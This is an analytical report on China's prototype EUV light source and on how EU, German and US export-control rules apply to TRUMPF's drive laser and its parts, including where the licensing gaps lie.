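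The 15-watt figure is much less plausible as power delivered to a scanner. It would be 1.5 percent of the laser's 1,000 watts, the same overall yield that ASML gets with more than twice the conversion efficiency. If Langdao's source lost a similar share of its light to ASML's, it would need a conversion efficiency of at least 3 percent to deliver 15 watts. If the 15 watts is light leaving the plasma, perhaps 5 to 7 watts would reach a scanner, enough for about three wafers an hour. TRUMPF's 40-kilowatt laser is 40 times as powerful as Langdao's.

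Langdao's laser is probably solid-state, though the reported specifications don't identify its type. They most closely match a source at ETH Zurich that Hu and colleagues describe, in which a 1,300-watt, 1-micrometre laser produced 23 watts of EUV light, a conversion efficiency of 1.8 percent. A modern carbon dioxide source would normally convert more than 2 percent. Kilowatt lasers of the kind used at ETH Zurich are already on the market.

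There is some evidence that Langdao's prototype uses a carbon dioxide laser. Shangguan News's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%* (2026) reports that staff described the technical route as the same as that of the leading foreign maker. They may have meant only that both use laser-produced plasma, which is how TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* (2026) describes Langdao's method. If the laser uses carbon dioxide, the prototype is an early Chinese version of TRUMPF's approach. If it is solid-state, Langdao has avoided the need for TRUMPF's type of laser, but so far only at a power level suited to testing and inspection.

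### From a prototype to a factory

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. ASML's sources went from about 10 watts in 2010 to 250 in 2018. At that pace, Langdao would reach 250 watts around 2034. It could go faster because it knows which designs have worked. For the domestic output estimated above, 100 watts would be enough. According to HardverFokusz, Langdao is already developing a more powerful model that has passed proof of concept.

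Langdao lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation, or a little over four days. A chip factory needs a source that runs for months and gives every exposure the same dose, with maintenance stops the factory can plan around. Three months of operation is more than 2,000 hours.

Fast tin ions and stray droplets do more damage to the collector mirror the longer the source runs, and a shorter laser wavelength probably makes this worse. In simulations by Hemminga and colleagues, the ratio of the energy that moves the tin to the energy the tin radiates roughly doubles as the wavelength falls from 10.6 to 1 micrometres. A subsidised chipmaker might accept frequent mirror changes, but only if someone in China can supply enough mirrors.

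Even if 90 percent of the source is domestic, as claimed, the other 10 percent is unidentified and could include the parts that are hardest to replace. Series production is a separate difficulty. China has moved beyond prototypes with an older, simpler type of scanner, but it took a long time. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun to produce scanners that print with 193-nanometre light through a film of water. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) puts the first delivery at five machines, which still have to be validated in a chip plant. ASML has sold such scanners since the 2000s.

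### Mirrors may take longer than the laser

Many observers expect the rest of the scanner to delay China more than the light source will. Korean specialists cited in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Langdao's estimate of three to five years is compatible with this because it covers only the light source. Both sides' statements warrant some skepticism. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor in Seoul, points out that announcing a prototype can help a state-backed project attract money.

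Putting the mirrors first makes good technical sense. A weak source slows a scanner, but a chipmaker can compensate with more time or more machines. If the projection mirrors have the wrong shape, the pattern blurs, and a longer exposure won't sharpen it.

Poor mirror coatings also raise the power the laser must supply. If each of ten mirrors reflects 60 percent of the light instead of 67, a third as much light reaches the wafer, so the source has to be three times as strong for the same output. A machine that would have needed a 100-watt source and a 10-kilowatt drive laser then needs a 300-watt source and a 30-kilowatt laser.

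The Shenzhen machine fits this view because it made EUV light before it made any chips, but one prototype can't show whether the mirrors, the wafer stage or something else held it back. TMTPost cites Chinese brokers' estimates that put the optics at 24 to 33 percent of a scanner's value and the source at 15 to 20 percent. It also names the Changchun optics institute as a domestic supplier of collector mirrors and coatings. But success with collectors, which only have to gather light, is limited evidence about projection mirrors, which have to form the image.

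### Measurements that would decide it

Conversion efficiency on a laboratory target won't settle whether China can do without TRUMPF. A few other measurements would come much closer:

- *Laser power on tin.* A Chinese laser that delivered 10 kilowatts to tin droplets, at 3 percent conversion or better, would remove most of the need to copy TRUMPF's.
- *Source power at the scanner's entrance.* An average of 100 watts over 1,000 hours, with an even dose, would be enough for useful domestic production. If Chinese sources are still below 50 watts in 2030, the case for TRUMPF's lead will look much stronger.
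- *Collector life.* The loss of reflectivity per billion pulses would show whether a solid-state or discharge source can run for months at an acceptable cost.
- *Working chips per day.* This tests the projection mirrors and the rest of the scanner together with the source.
- *The tenth machine.* If it performs like the first, China has suppliers as well as a prototype.

The laser measurement will probably come first, because a laboratory can make it without a scanner.

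## What German export licensing covers and what it leaves open

Export licensing can slow China's work on EUV light only where China needs something from abroad. European rules on dual-use items (products, software and technology with civilian and military uses) cover TRUMPF's drive laser. But TRUMPF sells the laser to ASML, inside the EU, where most dual-use goods can move without a licence. The Netherlands licenses the finished scanner, so it has more say than Germany over where the laser ends up.

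### The entries that apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the common rules. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU, and national authorities decide on the applications. In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) does this. BAFA also applies the German foreign trade ordinance, whose export list can add items not on the EU list.

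The limits below are from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced Annex I in November 2025.

| Entry | What it covers | Licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 6A005.d.3.a | Carbon dioxide lasers with a continuous beam | 15 kW |
| 6A005.d.3.b | Carbon dioxide lasers with pulses longer than 10 microseconds | 10 kW average or 100 kW peak |
| 6A005.d.3.c | Carbon dioxide lasers with pulses of 10 microseconds or less | 2.5 kW average or 5 J per pulse |
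| 6A205.d | Carbon dioxide lasers at 9 to 11 micrometres with pulses under 200 nanoseconds, more than 250 times a second | 500 W average |
| 3B001.f.1.a | Scanners using light with a wavelength below 193 nm, and components specially designed for them | No minimum |

The drive laser's pulses are far shorter than 10 microseconds, so the 2.5-kilowatt limit applies. The laser's 40 kilowatts is 16 times that limit. The 500-watt limit comes instead from nuclear export controls, because lasers of this kind can help enrich uranium.

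The laser entries are less clear about an amplifier that TRUMPF ships on its own. The list defines a laser as an item that produces coherent light through stimulated emission, which an amplifier arguably does. But entry 6A205 mentions amplifiers for dye lasers and only "lasers" for carbon dioxide. The scanner entry applies more clearly because it includes specially designed components of any power. The list refers to that same entry for excimer lasers made for lithography, the type used in older scanners, so its drafters evidently considered a scanner's laser to be one of the scanner's components.

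The seed lasers produce only a few watts, so a general-purpose model of the kind Access Laser made falls below the power limits, but a seed module built for ASML's source probably needs a licence under the scanner entry. Windows and mirrors specially designed for a listed laser have their own entry, 6A005.e, which should include the diamond windows in the amplifiers. An ordinary cable or coolant hose needs no licence.

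A newer Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a summary by a maker of export-control software, mentions additions for EUV lithography and EUV masks but no change to the laser limits. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update follows 2025 decisions by three international control groups and further commitments by EU states.

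Member states can add their own controls without waiting for these updates. Germany and the Netherlands both had national lists before the EU's 2025 revision, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. One member state can also require licences for items on another's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). If Germany listed an amplifier part that Annex I missed, the Netherlands could apply the German entry to its own exporters.

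### From Ditzingen to Veldhoven

A new laser stays within the EU on its way to ASML. According to a European Commission report on the regulation, transfers between member states need a licence only for particularly sensitive items, which are listed in Annex IV. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that some of the 2025 changes affect that annex. The annex has mostly covered areas such as stealth, missile and nuclear technology, so the drive laser is probably not on it. If it isn't listed, TRUMPF can deliver it without applying to BAFA for a licence, though the paperwork must state that the goods need one if they leave the EU.

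ASML applies to the Dutch government for a licence to export the finished scanner. The Dutch let a licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019 and have not allowed an EUV scanner into China since. If they decided to allow one, Germany could ask them to refuse on grounds of German security, but the consultation that follows is not binding. Germany could also try to stop the lasers from reaching ASML in Veldhoven. That would halt EUV production for every ASML customer, including those in allied countries, so Germany seems unlikely to do it over a sale to China.

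### A replacement amplifier for Taiwan or South Korea

Exporting an amplifier specially designed for EUV scanners requires a licence. The authority in the exporter's home country decides, and the exporter is normally the company that has the contract with the foreign customer. Chipmakers generally buy their service from ASML, so the Dutch authority probably decides on many of these exports, even when the parts ship from Ditzingen. If the parts are in Germany, the Dutch authority has to consult Germany, and a German objection is binding. If TRUMPF itself is the exporter, the German authority, BAFA, decides.

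In both countries, the licensing authority considers the same grounds, which are international commitments, foreign and security policy, how the customer will use the part, and the risk of diversion. A well-known chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea should pass easily, but the exporter still needs an individual licence or a global one that covers many shipments. The EU's broadest general licence, which lets exporters ship to countries such as the United States and Japan without applying, doesn't cover Taiwan or South Korea.

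Delay is the bigger worry. If a chipmaker writes off a €240 million scanner over five years, each idle day costs about €130,000 in depreciation, not counting lost chip production. A global licence and spare parts stored near the factory avoid most of the delay.

### The same amplifier for China

An application to export the amplifier to China would follow the same procedure but would almost certainly be refused. In June 2026 ASML said that it had never delivered an EUV machine to China, nor any components, modules or equipment specially developed for one, according to trend's *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* (2026). China therefore has no lawfully delivered EUV scanner that could need a replacement amplifier, so an order for one would point to an attempt to build or copy an EUV source.

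This is an inference from the rules and Dutch practice. BAFA doesn't normally publish individual licence decisions, and news reports don't appear to describe one on an EUV laser, so there is no known German precedent for refusing or approving such a licence.

### Lasers below the limits

Most industrial carbon dioxide lasers can go to China without a licence. Machines for cutting sheet metal typically use a continuous beam of a few kilowatts, well under the 15-kilowatt limit. This leaves a gap, because TRUMPF and Mitsubishi Electric both started with lasers of this type before making EUV amplifiers. A Chinese team could buy several, remove the mirrors that make each one lase by itself, and try to send short pulses through them in series. It would still have to work out the seed, the timing and the isolation, but it would start with proven gas-discharge hardware. Annex I would apply to exports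 of the finished chain, but it would not have stopped the team from buying the lasers.

The limits for solid-state lasers are much tighter. For efficient, well-focused pulsed lasers, the limits start at about 100 watts at 1 micrometre and can be as low as 1 watt at 2 micrometres. A European company would therefore usually need a licence to sell a solid-state drive laser to China, though that matters less where Chinese laboratories build their own.

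An unlisted laser can still need a licence because of how the buyer intends to use it. Under Article 4 of the regulation, an exporter must apply for a licence if the authority tells it that the goods may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. The definition of military end use is fairly narrow. It covers putting the goods into military equipment, or using them to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A laser for a nominally civilian EUV project doesn't easily fit this definition, even if the army later buys some of the chips.

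It is also debatable whether the military rule applies to China. The regulation recognises embargoes imposed by the EU's Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council, whereas the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by European leaders.

Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows the economics ministry to block a single transaction that endangers essential security interests, even if the goods are not on a control list. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. Such an order could stop a suspicious sale of cutting lasers if the ministry learns of it in time.

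### Knowledge and used parts

The European Commission's list also covers technology "required" to develop, produce or use listed goods. Emailing the drawings of an EUV amplifier to China counts as an export, even if the recipient is the company's own subsidiary. "Required" covers only knowledge "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, so general expertise in gas lasers is not controlled. Software and instructions needed to install, run and repair a licensed machine can go with it.

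The control list exempts public information and the minimum that a patent application has to contain, so Chinese engineers are free to read what TRUMPF and ASML have published about isolation, including their patents.

Export licensing is least effective when employees change jobs. An engineer who takes controlled files to China without a licence breaks export law, but one who takes only experience is much harder to stop. EU rules on technical assistance can require a licence for advice and training, but for dual-use goods they apply mainly when there is a link to weapons or a military end use. Trade-secret law and employment contracts probably protect TRUMPF more than BAFA can, though they also have limits if the reports about the Shenzhen prototype's engineers are true.

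The list applies to both new and used goods, so a second-hand amplifier needs a licence to leave the EU. But most EUV scanners are already outside the EU, and parts resold there fall under local law and any conditions attached to the original licence. Enforcement then depends on customs officers recognising a part that may have passed through several dealers.

The US Commerce Department has told ASML that some of its high-end technology may have reached China despite the export ban, as ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *ASML-Fertigungsmaschinerie sol nach China gelagt sein* (2026) reports. ASML rejects the allegation, but its denial concerns its own deliveries and would still be true if someone else had resold parts.

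### American law and the fight over components

American export rules can apply to American parts and technology abroad. For most goods going to China, the United States claims authority over a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The drive laser's American content has included II-VI's diamond windows and Access Laser's seed lasers. TRUMPF's sales are about €16 million per scanner, which puts the threshold at up to €4 million. That seems high for windows and a small laser, though TRUMPF doesn't publish the breakdown.

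Another American rule covers products made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. When the United States extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. In effect, it left decisions about those exports to governments that it expected to apply similar restrictions.

Congress is now considering whether to take that discretion away. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that had not become law by early December 2026, would make allies copy American restrictions on chipmaking equipment or face American controls on their own tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The bill targets the older scanners that print through a film of water, and support for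 machines already in China. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training among the services it would cut off.

The direct effect on TRUMPF's laser would be small, because China has no officially delivered EUV scanners to service and older scanners use excimer lasers. The indirect effect could be larger, because if the United States can dictate Dutch rules for older scanners, it can try to dictate German rules for laser parts.

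People who want tighter controls argue that a ban on finished machines achieves little if China can buy the parts and assemble its own. The US House of Representatives' select committee on China made this argument in 2025, when it called for restrictions on components for Chinese toolmakers. The reported use of old ASML parts in the Shenzhen prototype supports the argument.

The Dutch and the EU object mostly to the United States making the decision. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" ahead of a summit on 2 December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) reports that EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic also wants controls that allies agree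 on. Lost sales are another concern, with up to $9 billion at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal expects China to provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026.

TRUMPF's own position is too general to count as a demand about licensing. Kuo (2026), in *Trumpf recalibrates strategy as Chinese competition heats up in semiconductors, machine tools*, describes a company trying to stay flexible as trade and policy risks shift. The German engineering association VDMA has complained more bluntly for years that BAFA takes too long and that customers go elsewhere while they wait. That complaint is stronger for cutting machines, which have many makers, than for a laser with one maker and one buyer.

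Tighter controls could also backfire. Schilling warns in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* that a servicing ban could help China, presumably by giving its chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from domestic toolmakers. China can retaliate too. A German coatings company that supplies ASML faced a shutdown because it lacked Chinese rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

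Listing more components would add little control over the drive laser, since the scanner entry already includes specially designed parts. Lowering the 15-kilowatt limit on continuous lasers would close a bigger gap, but it would also require licences for ordinary cutting machines, and it would work only if Japan did the same for Mitsubishi Electric.
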